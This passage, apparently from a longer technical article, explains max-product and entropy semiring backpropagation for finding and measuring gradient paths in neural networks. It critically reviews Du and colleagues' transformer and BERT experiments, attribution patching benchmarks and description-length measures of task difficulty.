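With absolute values, finding the highest-weight path is equivalent to finding the shortest path when each edge has length $-\log|w|$, as with probabilities. Unlike a probability, $|w|$ can exceed 1, which makes the length negative, but this isn't a problem in a graph without cycles.

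### Recovering the path

To recover the top path as well as its weight, lines 8 and 9 store a back-pointer, a record of the next node on the path, each time they find a better value. Following the pointers from $x$ then gives the path. When a walk that follows the highest values crosses a negative edge, it switches to the lowest values, and it switches back at the next negative edge.

In the two-stage example, `hi_next[x]` is $b$. The edge to $b$ has label −3, so the walk continues with `lo_next[b]`, which is $c$, and `lo_next[c]`, which is $e$. The edge from $c$ to $e$ has label −2, so the walk switches back to `hi_next[e]`, which is $y$. The path is x → b → c → e → y. Starting from `lo_next[x]` instead gives x → a → c → e → y, the path with weight −4. Node $c$ needs both pointers because they lead to different nodes, `hi_next[c]` to $d$ and `lo_next[c]` to $e$. If several paths tie for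 the highest weight, the pointers lead to the one the pass found first.

Following the pointers takes little time compared with the pass. DuSell estimated that a modest-sized recurrent language model, with 1,000 hidden units and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, has about 30 million edges for each word it reads. In a simple layered network, by contrast, the path's length is proportional to the number of layers.

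The pointers must come from the same comparison as the maximum. In a longer write-up, *Analyzing Neural Network Optimization with Gradient Tracing*, DuSell instead computes the ordinary gradient and points each node to the neighbour that contributes the largest term to its gradient. This version compares totals over many paths, as the greedy search for BERT does, and it fails on the same small graph, returning the path with weight 4 instead of the one with weight 5. Only the version in DuSell's slides is backpropagation in another semiring, although he describes the method in general that way.

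### Layers and token vectors

Neural networks work with vectors and matrices, and their backward passes contain many additions inside larger operations. If a layer computes $v = Wu$, the ordinary backward pass adds the contributions from all the outputs, and the max-product pass has to compare them:

$$B[u_i] = \sum_j W_{ji}\, B[v_j] \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad B[u_i] = \max_j \; W_{ji}\, B[v_j].$$

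This form is for non-negative numbers. For signed numbers, the pairs replace the single values. The PyTorch discussion mentions a less obvious case, in which a program adds one vector to each of three rows of a matrix, so every coordinate of the vector feeds three results. Ordinary backpropagation adds the three contributions within a single operation, so replacing only the additions between operations would leave that addition unchanged.

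The same rule combines the coordinates of a token's vector with $\oplus$, so in the max-product case the aggregated derivative is the highest value over all coordinates. If three coordinates have the pairs $(-1, 4)$, $(-6, 2)$ and $(1, 3)$, the token's pair is $(-6, 4)$. The extra node that stands for the whole token has its own back-pointers, which identify the coordinate where each path begins.

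A token's value therefore describes only the highest-weight path from any of its coordinates, so coordinates can't cancel each other out the way they can in the ordinary aggregate. But adding coordinates can raise the maximum and never lower it, which makes values hard to compare between models whose vectors have different numbers of coordinates.

The sign of a path is also less meaningful here than in the two-stage example. A positive weight means that raising the coordinate raises the output, but which direction along a coordinate represents a feature is usually arbitrary. If the network stored the coordinate with the opposite sign and the next operation corrected for this, the coordinate's most positive path would become its most negative one. This is a reason to prefer absolute values when the paths start at a token's vector.

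### The best path through a chosen edge

The top gradient path passes through only one edge at each step, so seeing how close the other edges come requires the weight of the best path through each of them. The inside-outside speed-up computes the total weight of all paths through an edge from $u$ to $v$ with label $w$ as $F[u] \otimes w \otimes B[v]$, where $F$ and $B$ are the forward and backward totals. When $\oplus$ is a maximum, the same product gives the weight of the best path through the edge.

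With pairs, the forward pass in the two-stage example gives $F[a] = (2, 2)$ and $F[b] = (-3, -3)$, so $F[c] = (-3, 2)$. For the edge from $c$ to $e$, we compute $(-3, 2) \otimes (-2, -2) \otimes (1, 1) = (-4, 6)$. The table shows the results and the ordinary sum for the four edges where the paths divide.

| Edge | Weights of the paths through it | Sum | Lowest | Highest | Largest absolute value |
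|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x → a | 2, −4 | −2 | −4 | 2 | 4 |
| x → b | −3, 6 | 3 | −3 | 6 | 6 |
| c → d | 2, −3 | −1 | −3 | 2 | 3 |
| c → e | −4, 6 | 2 | −4 | 6 | 6 |

The best path overall goes through $b$ and $e$. The best path through $a$ has one third of that path's weight when we compare signed weights and two thirds when we compare absolute values, so the branch through $a$ looks less important under the signed measure.

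For the node $c$, the product is $F[c] \otimes B[c] = (-3, 2) \otimes (-2, 1)$. The four pairwise products are 6, −3, −4 and 2, which are the weights of all four paths, and the result is again $(-4, 6)$.

Aji and McEliece describe the same quantity in decoding messages sent over a noisy channel. For each possible value of each bit, a decoder computes the likelihood of the most likely valid message in which the bit has that value. Choosing the value with the higher likelihood for each bit recovers the most likely message overall, if there are no ties.

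### The top path and the total

For non-negative path weights, the maximum and the sum limit each other. If there are $N$ paths, then

$$\max_P w(P) \;\le\; \sum_P w(P) \;\le\; N \cdot \max_P w(P).$$

The sum of the $N$ absolute path weights is at least the largest weight and at most $N$ times that weight. In the two-stage example, the largest of the four absolute weights is 6 and their sum is 15, so $6 \le 15 \le 24$. The top path's share of the total therefore lies between $1/N$ and 1. In a network with millions of paths, this range is so wide that it barely constrains the actual share.

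With signed weights, the left-hand inequality fails because the weights can cancel. In the two-stage example, the largest path weight is 6 but the gradient is 1. For the function $e^s + (s-t)\,t$ at $s = 2$, $t = 1$, the gradient with respect to $t$ is zero, while the pairs give $(-1, 1)$. The max-product pass can therefore detect strong paths even when they cancel to zero in the ordinary gradient.

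Connecting ten copies of the two-stage example in series gives a program that still computes $y = x$ and has a gradient of 1. It has only 80 edges but $4^{10}$, or about a million, paths. The top path has weight $6^{10}$, which is about 60 million times the gradient but only 0.01% of the total absolute path weight of $15^{10}$, or about 577 billion. It is about 110 times as heavy as the average path. Du and colleagues suggest a ranked list of paths for future work, but even the thousand heaviest paths together carry at most about 10% of the total, so such a list would not capture most of the weight either.

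A component can also matter a great deal without containing any high-weight path. Suppose one branch has a single path of weight 2 and another has a million paths of weight 0.01. The highest-weight path goes through the first branch, but holding that branch's values fixed would lower the derivative only from 10,002 to 10,000. Holding the second branch's values fixed would lower it to 2. The result also depends on how the program is written, since computing $2x$ as $x + x$ halves the weight of the best path.

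Two backward passes with absolute values measure the top path's share of the total weight. The pass with maximum gives the largest path weight, and the pass with addition gives the total, $Z$. If the ratio of the largest path weight to $Z$ is close to 1, the top path accounts for most of the total absolute weight. If the ratio is tiny, the top path shows only where the strongest single connection runs, and comparing components requires the total absolute weight passing through each one.

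## What max-product backpropagation showed in transformers (2023)

Du and colleagues used the top gradient path to compare the parts of a transformer layer, first in a small network trained on an artificial task and then in BERT. In both, they looked only at the point where a token's vector enters the layer and splits into four branches.

### Queries, keys, values and the skip connection

Three of the branches belong to the attention mechanism. The layer multiplies the vector $h_t$ at position $t$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It compares each position's query with the keys of all positions and converts the results into attention weights with a function called the softmax,

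$$a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_r \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates in a query. The fourth branch, the skip connection, carries $h_t$ past the attention mechanism. With a single attention head, and leaving out normalization and a final matrix, the result at position $t$ is

$$z_t = h_t + \sum_s a_{ts}\, v_s.$$

Queries and keys determine how much each position takes from the others, and values determine what it takes. A token's query and skip connection affect only the result at its own position, but its key and value can affect the result at every position.

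Du and colleagues compute the whole top path from the output back to the input, but inspect it only at this branch point because they want to compare it with what they expect of the attention mechanism. The four branches have known functions, while most other nodes on the path are single vector coordinates, which usually have no agreed meaning. At the branch point, the backward pass has a candidate value from each branch, which is the weight of the best path that continues through it. Du and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign that the branch is critical to the prediction.

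### A task with a predictable solution

To test this interpretation, Du and colleagues designed a task called FirstTokenRepeatedOnce. The input is a sequence of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 20, and the network has to determine whether the first number appears again. With four numbers instead of ten, 1, 4, 6, 1 would be true and 3, 4, 6, 2 would be false. The first number never appears more than twice, so a single repeated token determines the answer in each true sequence. They generated 10,000 sequences and trained a transformer with one layer, two attention heads and a hidden size of 16 until it reached 100% accuracy on the validation data.

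The obvious solution is to compare the first number with all the others, much as attention compares a query with keys. Du and colleagues therefore predicted that the max-product gradient would run mainly through the query of the first token and the keys of the other tokens, and be especially high for the key of the repeated token. The results matched this prediction, and the key of the repeated token had the highest value across all tokens and branches.

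The test could have failed, because comparing two numbers is symmetric. A network could also match the repeated token's query with the first token's key, provided that its classifier uses the result at the repeated token's position. If the classifier uses only the first position, the other tokens can influence the answer only through their keys and values, so the architecture guarantees part of the outcome. Even then, the architecture would not force the first token's path through its query or make the repeated token stand out from the other eight.

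However, Du and colleagues inferred which components should be important from the task, rather than measuring importance in the trained network. Perfect accuracy shows that the network solves the task, but not that it does so in the expected way, so the result supports the measure only if their assumption about the network is correct. They could have tested this assumption by replacing the key of the repeated token with the key of another number and seeing whether the answer changed.

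The network may still need a branch that has a low max-product value. If all positions had the same value vector, changing the attention weights would have no effect, because the weights always add up to 1. The network can therefore use the match between a query and a key only if the value vectors differ. Every path from a query or key to the output has a coordinate of some value vector as one of its factors, even though the path doesn't pass through the value branch.

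### Subject-verb agreement in BERT

For the second experiment, Du and colleagues used a pretrained BERT with six layers, a hidden size of 512 and eight attention heads. They took 1,000 sentences, each with at least one attractor before the verb, from a dataset that Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg published in 2016. They used spaCy, a language-processing program, to identify the subjects and attractors. They then removed the sentences in which BERT splits one of these words into several tokens, which left 670.

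They masked the verb and compared BERT's probabilities for its singular and plural forms. In "all the other albums produced by this band [MASK] their own article", the correct form is "have", and the attractor "band" favors "has". The output $y$ is the log-probability of the correct form minus that of the incorrect form. The normalizing constant cancels, so $y$ equals the difference in scores that Lu and colleagues had used for their influence patterns.

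For subjects, the top path mostly followed the skip connection in the first five layers. In the last layer it ran entirely through attention, with 76% of the max-product gradient passing through the keys. The pattern for attractors was similar, with most of the last layer's gradient in the keys, but the figures were smaller than for subjects. Averaged over all tokens, the top path mostly followed the skip connection in every layer, and the rest was split more evenly between keys and values.

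Du and colleagues speculate that BERT can make the verb agree with the right noun only if it weights the subject and the attractors properly, because the masked position uses the keys to weight the other tokens. This would explain the high values in the keys and the larger values for the subject.

BERT's architecture explains some of these results. BERT predicts the verb from the final vector at the masked position. In the last layer, another token's skip connection and query affect only that token's own final vector, which BERT doesn't use for this prediction. Every path from the subject, or from an article, adverb or comma, must therefore go through that token's key or value in this layer. The top path would run entirely through attention in any network of this kind, trained or untrained, so the experiment shows only how the paths divide between keys and values.

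In the last layer, only the masked token can have a path through the skip connection, so the skip connection's lead in the average over all tokens must come entirely from that token. Du and colleagues take the difference between subjects and this average as a sign that the last-layer behavior is specific to nouns, but a fairer comparison would leave out the masked token and compare subjects with other kinds of words. The more even division between keys and values in the average could still reflect something about nouns, though the masked token also contributes to it.

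The result for the first five layers is evidence about BERT, because the subject's information has to reach the masked position at some point, and the strongest path could have moved there in any of the six layers. Lu and colleagues found the same late move with their greedy search. They used sentences built from templates and averaged over inputs, while Du and colleagues used natural sentences and an exact search for each one, so the result does not depend on those choices. But both methods multiply local derivatives, so they would share any error that comes from using derivatives to judge importance.

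In Lu and colleagues' examples, subjects had a positive influence on the correct verb form and attractors a negative one. The max-product value doesn't show this difference because it describes only the most positive path from each word, and a word that lowers the score overall can still have strong positive paths. The lowest path weight doesn't show the sign of the total influence either.

### Does a top path identify an important component?

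Du and colleagues claim in their abstract that their experiments validate the idea that gradient flow through a component reflects its importance. They did not test this by removing or replacing any component in either network. A small calculation shows how keys and values can differ in path weight and in importance.

Suppose the masked position attends only to the subject and one attractor, and all vectors have one coordinate. The query at the masked position is 2. The subject's value is 3 and the attractor's is −1, where positive numbers favor the correct verb. The subject's key is $k$ and the attractor's is 0. The attention weight on the subject is then $a = 1/(1 + e^{-2k})$, and the attention output is $z = 3a - (1 - a) = 4a - 1$. The table compares evenly divided attention with attention almost entirely on the subject.

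| | k = 0 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight on the subject | 0.5 | 0.99995 |
| Output z | 1 | 3.0 |
| Derivative with respect to the subject's value | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Derivative with respect to the subject's key | 2 | 0.0004 |
| Highest path weight from the key, softmax as one operation | 1.5 | 0.0003 |
| Highest path weight from the key, softmax written out | 3 | 6 |
| Change in z if the subject gets the attractor's value | −2 | −4 |
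| Change in z if the subject gets the attractor's key | 0 | −2 |

In both columns, replacing the subject's value with the attractor's changes the output more than replacing its key. Yet the key has the higher path weight in three of the four cases. One of these is $k = 0$, where the two keys are equal and replacing one with the other changes nothing. A derivative measures the effect of a small change, which can differ from the effect of replacing the whole key.

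At $k = 5$, the max-product result depends on how the program computes the softmax. If the softmax is a single operation, the best path through the key has almost no weight. If the program computes the exponentials, their sum and the quotient separately, two paths have weights close to 6 and −6. These cancel in the ordinary gradient, but the max-product pass selects the positive one and gives a strong connection through the key. Rotating all queries and keys in the same way would also change individual path weights without changing any attention score.

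There are also many more paths through the keys than through the values. In the last layer of this BERT, each coordinate of the subject's vector feeds 512 value coordinates, split among eight heads of 64. Each value coordinate feeds one coordinate of the heads' output at the masked position, so 512 paths go through the values. Each coordinate of the subject's vector also feeds 512 key coordinates. Each key coordinate affects the attention weights of all $N$ tokens in the sentence, and each weight multiplies 64 value coordinates. So $512 \times 64N$ paths go through the keys, even if the softmax counts as one operation. For a sentence of 20 tokens, that is 1,280 times as many as through the values.

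So many paths run through the keys that the top path would almost always be one of them if all path weights came from the same distribution. But paths through the keys also have additional factors, including a derivative of the softmax that is never larger than ¼, and it is hard to predict which effect is larger. Running the same analysis on an untrained BERT would show how much of the 76% comes from the architecture. Each coordinate has only one path past the attention mechanism through the skip connection, but that path has a local derivative of 1, while many attention paths have several small factors. The top path can therefore go through the skip connection even when the attention paths carry more weight in total.

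Du and colleagues do not report what share of the total absolute path weight, $Z$, the top path carries. The single paths in Lu and colleagues' agreement tasks carried at most about a fifth of the positive influence. The nodes in their graph are whole vectors, so each of those paths combines an enormous number of paths between coordinates, and one path between coordinates probably carries far less. The 76% describes how the max-product gradient divides between branches, so it does not measure the top path's share of $Z$.

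Interventions on BERT give a different picture of how information about grammatical number moves from subject to verb. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao (2023) altered the part of BERT's vectors that encodes the subject's number. BERT chose the correct verb form 91% of the time before the change and the incorrect form up to 85% of the time after it. This is strong evidence that BERT uses the encoding. Hao found the encoding at the subject's position in the first layer and at the verb's position in the last. In the middle layers it was spread over several positions, especially when other words also indicated the subject's number. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) also reports, from causal interventions, that number information passes from the noun to the verb through intermediate tokens rather than directly.

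These findings are consistent with a strong direct path, because the path that stays at the subject's position until the last layer can be the heaviest single path even when most of the information flows along many lighter paths through other words. But they are evidence against using the heaviest path to describe how BERT handles agreement.

Du and colleagues warn that cognitive biases, wrong expectations and overlooked confounding factors can lead people to misinterpret gradient paths. Wrong expectations are a particular risk in the agreement study. The explanation in terms of keys is plausible, but if the values had ranked above the keys, there would have been an equally plausible explanation, since the values carry the content that the masked position receives.

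### Gradient scores and interventions since 2025

Researchers have since tested other gradient-based scores against interventions on a larger scale. The standard intervention, activation patching, replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a different input, for example the same sentence with another name, and measures the change in the output. Doing this separately for every component takes a long time in a large model. Attribution patching estimates the effect by multiplying the ordinary gradient by the difference between the two activations,

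$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \;\approx\; \nabla_a M \cdot \delta,$$

where $M$ is the output score, $a$ the original activation and $\delta$ the difference.

These tests suggest that gradients are useful for finding candidates but not reliable enough to replace interventions, though none of them used max-product scores. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, kept only the highest-scoring parts of a language model, patched everything else and measured how far the behavior differed from the full model's. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random selection gets about 0.7, attribution patching of connections between components scored 0.01 to 0.18, depending on the model and task. Averaging gradients over several points between the two inputs gave the best results overall. Scores for whole components did much worse, at 0.28 to 0.69 without averaging, probably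 in part because the benchmark counts all outgoing connections of each selected component. Estimates for individual components can also be far off. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, the gradient underestimated one attention head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th instead of 7th. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to nonlinear operations after the patched component and reduce it with a correction based on second derivatives. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a more serious failure, in which attribution patching was anti-correlated with the measured effects once training had converged.

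The better results for connections do not apply to the top gradient path. Attribution patching uses the ordinary gradient, which correctly estimates the effect of a sufficiently small change. The weight of the top path may not, because it omits every other path that the change would affect. The claim about keys and values concerns whole branches, so testing it would require patching each branch separately. The subject's keys in BERT's last layer would be replaced with those from a sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number, and the values would be replaced the same way in a second test, to compare how much each change alters the choice of verb.

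## The entropy of gradient paths and its test against task difficulty (2023)

The top gradient path may account for only a tiny share of the total absolute path weight, so Du and colleagues also proposed path entropy, which measures how evenly that total is spread across all paths. They expected it to be higher in networks trained on harder tasks, but their experiments did not support this.

### Definition and worked example

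The definition treats each path's share of $Z$ as a probability and takes the Shannon entropy of these shares,

$$H = -\sum_{P \in \mathcal{P}(x,y)} \frac{|w(P)|}{Z} \log \frac{|w(P)|}{Z}.$$

The entropy $H$ uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat. Its exponential $e^H$ is easier to interpret because it is the effective number of paths, or how many equally weighted paths would have the same entropy.

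The expectation semiring computes the entropy as before, except that each label $w$ becomes the pair $(|w|,\, -|w| \log |w|)$. The second number the pass returns, $S$, is therefore the earlier $R$ with its sign reversed, so $H = \log Z + S/Z$. Either sign gives the right entropy if the final formula matches, but Du and colleagues mix the two. Their equation for the pass includes the minus sign, while the surrounding text omits it from the lifted labels. Their final formula subtracts the second number divided by $Z$, which is correct only without the minus sign.

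In the two-stage example, the lifted labels are $(2, -1.386)$ for the edges $x \to a$ and $c \to e$, $(3, -3.296)$ for $x \to b$, and $(1, 0)$ for all the others. Node $c$ receives $(1, 0)$ from $d$ and $(2, -1.386)$ from $e$, so it has the pair $(3, -1.386)$, and so do $a$ and $b$. Node $x$ receives

$$(2, -1.386) \otimes (3, -1.386) = (6, -6.93)$$

from $a$ and

$$(3, -3.296) \otimes (3, -1.386) = (9, -14.05)$$

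from $b$. The total is $(15, -20.98)$, and the entropy is $\ln 15 - 20.98/15 \approx 1.31$ nats. The maximum for four paths is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The effective number of paths is about 3.7, so the four paths share the weight almost evenly. Mixing the two sign conventions would give 4.11 nats, which is impossible with four paths.

Adding the entropies of the two stages gives the same result. The first stage's branches have shares of 2/5 and 3/5, which give an entropy of 0.67 nats, and the second stage's have shares of 1/3 and 2/3, which give 0.64. Entropies add when stages follow one another and every path passes through the node between them. Ten copies of the program in series therefore have an entropy of 13.1 nats, or about 490,000 effective paths out of roughly a million.

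For a token's vector, the backward pass adds the pairs of all the coordinates before computing the entropy, so the result also depends on how evenly the weight is spread across the coordinates. If all 512 coordinates of a vector had identical pairs, the entropy of the token would exceed that of each coordinate by $\ln 512 \approx 6.2$ nats.

### What the entropy leaves out

Taking absolute values removes all information about cancellation. The two paths of weight −1 and 1 that cancel in $e^s + (s-t)\,t$ have entropy $\ln 2$, the same as if they reinforced each other. Removing both minus signs from the labels of the two-stage example would raise the gradient from 1 to 15 and leave the entropy unchanged.

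The entropy also does not depend on the overall size of the path weights. Dividing every path weight by a million changes neither the shares nor the entropy, so an input with almost no effect on the output can have the highest entropy in the network. Describing an input's influence fairly therefore also requires $Z$, which the same pass returns.

Low entropy guarantees that some path has a large share of the absolute weight. The entropy $H$ is the average of $-\log$ of the shares, which is at least $-\log$ of the largest share, so the top path's share is at least $e^{-H}$. In the two-stage example, this bound is 0.27 and the actual share is 6/15, or 0.4. But high entropy doesn't rule out a dominant path. If one path has half the weight and a trillion paths split the other half equally, the effective number of paths, $e^H$, is two million.

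Finally, the entropy doesn't identify the paths that carry the weight. Suppose the labels of $x \to a$ and $x \to b$ had absolute values 3 and 2 instead of 2 and 3. The entropy would still be 1.31, although the heavier branch would now be $a$. Li and Eisner give a way to detect such shifts, which they developed for translation forests. If $w'$ is the label of the same edge in a second graph with total $Z'$, lifting $w$ to $(|w|,\, -|w| \log |w'|)$ yields a second number $S'$, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two path distributions is

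$$\log Z' + \frac{S'}{Z} - H.$$

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and 0.08 nats for the swapped labels. It is infinite if a path has weight only in the first graph. For a neural network, the two graphs could come from two inputs of the same length.

### Sanity checks and the number of paths

Du and colleagues first checked whether the entropy behaves as expected in simple cases. In a pretrained BERT, longer sentences had higher entropy. They also trained multilayer perceptrons, networks of fully connected layers, on artificial data with four random features between 0 and 1. The label depended only on whether the first feature exceeded 0.5. Entropy rose with the size of the hidden layers and was consistently higher for the relevant feature than for the other three, especially in larger networks.

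The bound $H \le \log N$, where $N$ is the number of paths, accounts for the effects of sentence length and hidden size. A perceptron with $L$ hidden layers of $h$ units has $h^L$ paths from each input to the output, so the maximum entropy is $L \ln h$. In a transformer, attention can move a path to any position in each layer, so in a six-layer model with a sentence of $n$ tokens, a path from a given token to a given final position can follow any of $n^5$ sequences of positions. Going from 10 to 20 tokens raises the logarithm of this number by $5 \ln 2$, or about 3.5 nats, before counting the routes within each layer.

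The entropy doesn't have to rise when its maximum does, but it will if the new paths get shares comparable to those of the old ones. This would probably happen in untrained networks too. Both checks are useful for finding errors in the program, but they don't test whether the entropy reflects anything a network has learned.

The comparison between features is more informative, because all four have the same number of paths and share every edge beyond the first layer. Any difference in their entropy can therefore come only from the first-layer weights. The feature that determines the answer had the most dispersed paths, possibly because training gave many hidden units similar weights for it while leaving the weights for the others small and uneven. This makes it risky to take low entropy as a sign that a network relies on an input.

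Comparing graphs of different sizes requires the number of paths as well as the entropy. One pass can compute both, because several semirings can run side by side as one larger semiring, as Chang and colleagues do in speech recognition. With a 1 on every edge to count paths, each label becomes the triple $(1,\, |w|,\, -|w| \log |w|)$, and the pass returns $(4,\, 15,\, -20.98)$. For a large network, the count has to be stored as a logarithm.

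The two natural measures that use the count are the ratio $H / \log N$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the gap $\log N - H$, which is zero for equal weights. They behave differently as a network grows.

| Program | Number of paths | H | H / ln N | ln N − H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage example | 4 | 1.31 | 0.945 | 0.077 |
| Ten copies in series | 1,048,576 | 13.10 | 0.945 | 0.77 |
| 100 copies side by side, results added | 400 | 5.91 | 0.987 | 0.077 |

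The ratio stays the same when identical stages are connected in series, and the gap stays the same when identical parts run in parallel. A transformer processing longer sentences has more positions in parallel in every layer, but its paths also pass through several layers in series, so neither measure completely removes the effect of sentence length. The count must also either include or exclude paths through edges with a local derivative of zero, such as those into inactive hidden units. Including them measures how much of the whole network carries weight, while excluding them measures only how evenly the weight is spread among the remaining paths.

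### Measuring difficulty by description length

For the main experiment, Du and colleagues measured how hard a task is to learn by its minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits it takes to communicate the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the inputs. They followed a procedure from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020).

Alice has inputs and labels, and Bob has only the inputs. With $K$ possible labels and no knowledge of the task, Alice needs $\log_2 K$ bits per label. If both had the same trained model, a label to which the model gives probability $p$ would need only $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the total would equal the model's cross-entropy loss. But Bob doesn't have the trained model. In the online code, also called the prequential code, the two agree on an architecture, a random seed and a training procedure. Alice sends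 a first block of $t_1$ labels without a model. Both then train the same model on this block, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all $n$ labels have arrived. The total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \log_2 p_i\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \,\big|\, x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the model trained on the first $t_i$ examples and $t_m = n$.

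Suppose there are 1,000 binary labels and the blocks end at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. On an easy task, the model gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 after training on 100 examples, so each remaining label takes 0.152 bits to encode. The total is $100 + 900 \times 0.152 \approx 237$ bits. On a harder task, the model still gives each label a probability of 0.5 after 200 examples but reaches 0.9 for the correct labels after 400. The total is then $400 + 600 \times 0.152 \approx 491$ bits. The final models are equally good, so the difference in MDL reflects how much data they needed.

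Voita and Titov found such a difference when they trained classifiers to predict parts of speech from the internal vectors of ELMo, a language model older than BERT. As a control, they assigned each word a random tag, which a classifier can only memorize. In the lowest layer, the classifier was 96.3% accurate on the random tags and 93.7% accurate on the real ones. But the random tags had an online code length of 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones.

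MDL measures how hard a task is to learn, which can differ from how complex the learned solution is. According to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), the prequential code length depends on the learning algorithm and includes no penalty for model complexity, because the sender never transmits the model. Voita and Titov still interpret the excess of the online code length over the final model's loss as the code length of the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a similar excess, the prequential regret, is an upper bound on a description length for the trained parameters. This length is measured relative to the parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce, and it doesn't determine how many paths the trained parameters use. For example, a network may need many examples to discover that the label depends only on the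 17th number in a sequence, and then solve the task with a few paths from that position.

### The entropy of trained transformers

Du and colleagues expected harder tasks to give higher entropy because the network would need more of its paths. They trained transformers with two layers, a hidden size of 64, four attention heads and 36 output classes for 50 epochs on each task, with three random seeds per dataset. They compared the average path entropy over each task's examples with the task's MDL. They excluded runs with a validation accuracy of 90% or less, to leave out networks that had failed to learn the task.

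The inputs were sequences of 36 numbers. Most of the tasks had only two answers:

- ContainsTokenSet asks whether the sequence contains every number in a given set, such as 1, 2 and 3. Different sets give different tasks.
- Contains1 asks whether the number 1 occurs.
- AdjacentDuplicate asks whether two neighbouring numbers are the same anywhere in the sequence.
- FirstTokenRepeatedImmediately and FirstTokenRepeatedLast ask whether the first number equals the second or the last one.

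The last four tasks come from *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021). In the remaining family, BinCountOnes, the network counts the 1s in a sequence, with a precision set by the number of classes. With 12 classes, one to three 1s give the first class, four to six the second, and so on. With 36 classes, the network has to count exactly. The number of classes must divide 36, so there are eight possible versions.

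The hypothesis failed. Among the binary tasks, entropy fell roughly linearly as MDL rose. For BinCountOnes, entropy fell and then rose, in what looked like a quadratic curve. The number of paths can't explain these results, and dividing by $\log N$ would only rescale them, because the architecture and sequence length were the same for every task.

Du and colleagues conjecture a kind of phase change to explain the two patterns. A network can solve a very easy task without concentrating its gradient on particular paths. A somewhat harder task forces it to concentrate the gradient, so the entropy falls. Beyond some threshold of difficulty, the task requires more of the network, and the entropy rises again. They conclude that entropy and difficulty are related in some way and call the patterns "somewhat mystifying".

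This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Du and colleagues describe the shapes from a scatter plot and do not report a statistical test of either. Three seeds per dataset show how much the entropy varies between training runs but do not add new tasks. An explanation that allows entropy to fall in one range and rise in another can also fit almost any pattern unless it specifies the threshold in advance.

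The rise for BinCountOnes could come from using MDL to measure difficulty. A binary label contains at most 1 bit of information, while one of 36 equally likely labels contains $\log_2 36 \approx 5.2$ bits. Tasks with more classes can therefore have a higher MDL even if the network learns them equally quickly. Voita and Titov also report a compression ratio, which divides the length of the uniform code, $n \log_2 K$, by the length of the online code. Plotting entropy against this ratio, with $K$ set to the number of classes actually in use, would partly separate difficulty from the number of classes.

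Several experiments could test the conjecture itself:

- Harder binary tasks should eventually show the same rise as BinCountOnes. If they don't, the rise probably has more to do with the number of classes than with difficulty.
- Measuring the entropy before and during training would show whether networks concentrate their gradient at all. On very easy tasks, the entropy should stay near its initial value, and on moderately hard ones it should fall.
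- If low entropy means that a network depends on fewer of its parts, then the networks at the bottom of the curve should lose the least accuracy when someone removes randomly chosen heads or hidden units.

The last test is the most important because it does not rely on derivatives. Splitting one edge into several parallel ones, for example, can change the entropy without changing what the network computes.

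### Attractors and sentence difficulty

Du and colleagues also looked for a relationship between entropy and difficulty within a single network. They chose 1,000 subject-verb agreement sentences from the dataset by Linzen and colleagues, with equal numbers containing one, two, three and four attractors. For each sentence, they computed the entropy of BERT's gradient graph, averaged over all the tokens. Because longer sentences have more paths, they grouped the sentences by length, into 10–20, 20–30, 30–40 and 40–50 tokens. Within each group, they computed the Spearman correlation, which measures how consistently one quantity rises with another, between entropy and the number of attractors. They found almost no correlation in any group.

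The grouping by length doesn't explain the missing correlation. Sentences within a group still differ quite a bit in length, and if those with more attractors tend to be longer, the difference in length would create a positive correlation even if difficulty had no effect.

Averaging over tokens is a more likely reason for missing an effect. In a 40-token sentence with four attractors, the subject and attractors are only five of the tokens. Each of the other 35 counts equally, even if it has almost no influence on the verb, because entropy doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights. A comparison restricted to the subject and attractors, or an average weighted by each token's $Z$, would be more sensitive.

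Du and colleagues acknowledge that the number of attractors may also be a poor measure of difficulty for BERT, although researchers often use it as one. *Universal Transformers* (2018), for instance, gives "The ratio of men to women and children is not clear" as a sentence with three attractors and treats it as harder than sentences with one or two. *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (2019) likewise groups BERT's results by the number of attractors. In that test, BERT receives the whole sentence except the verb, so it can use words on both sides, whereas earlier models had to predict the verb from the preceding words alone.

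Later experiments suggest that the effect of attractors depends on the other words in the sentence. *Does BERT really agree?* (2022) finds that attractors in a separate embedded clause, which BERT had seemed able to ignore, do affect it when the usual patterns of words and meaning are disrupted. In *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022) compared BERT with human participants on meaningful and nonsensical sentences. Both made more errors on the nonsensical ones, especially with an attractor, and the effect of meaning was stronger for BERT. Familiar word combinations may therefore help BERT find the right verb form despite several attractors in ordinary sentences like those of Linzen and colleagues.

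Pairs of meaningful and nonsensical sentences with the same structure and number of tokens would allow a better test, since their difficulty would differ while the number of paths stayed the same. A simpler option is to measure how difficult each sentence is for BERT itself, using the difference between the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect verb forms, which the forward pass already computes.

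## Equivalent networks with different path statistics (2024)

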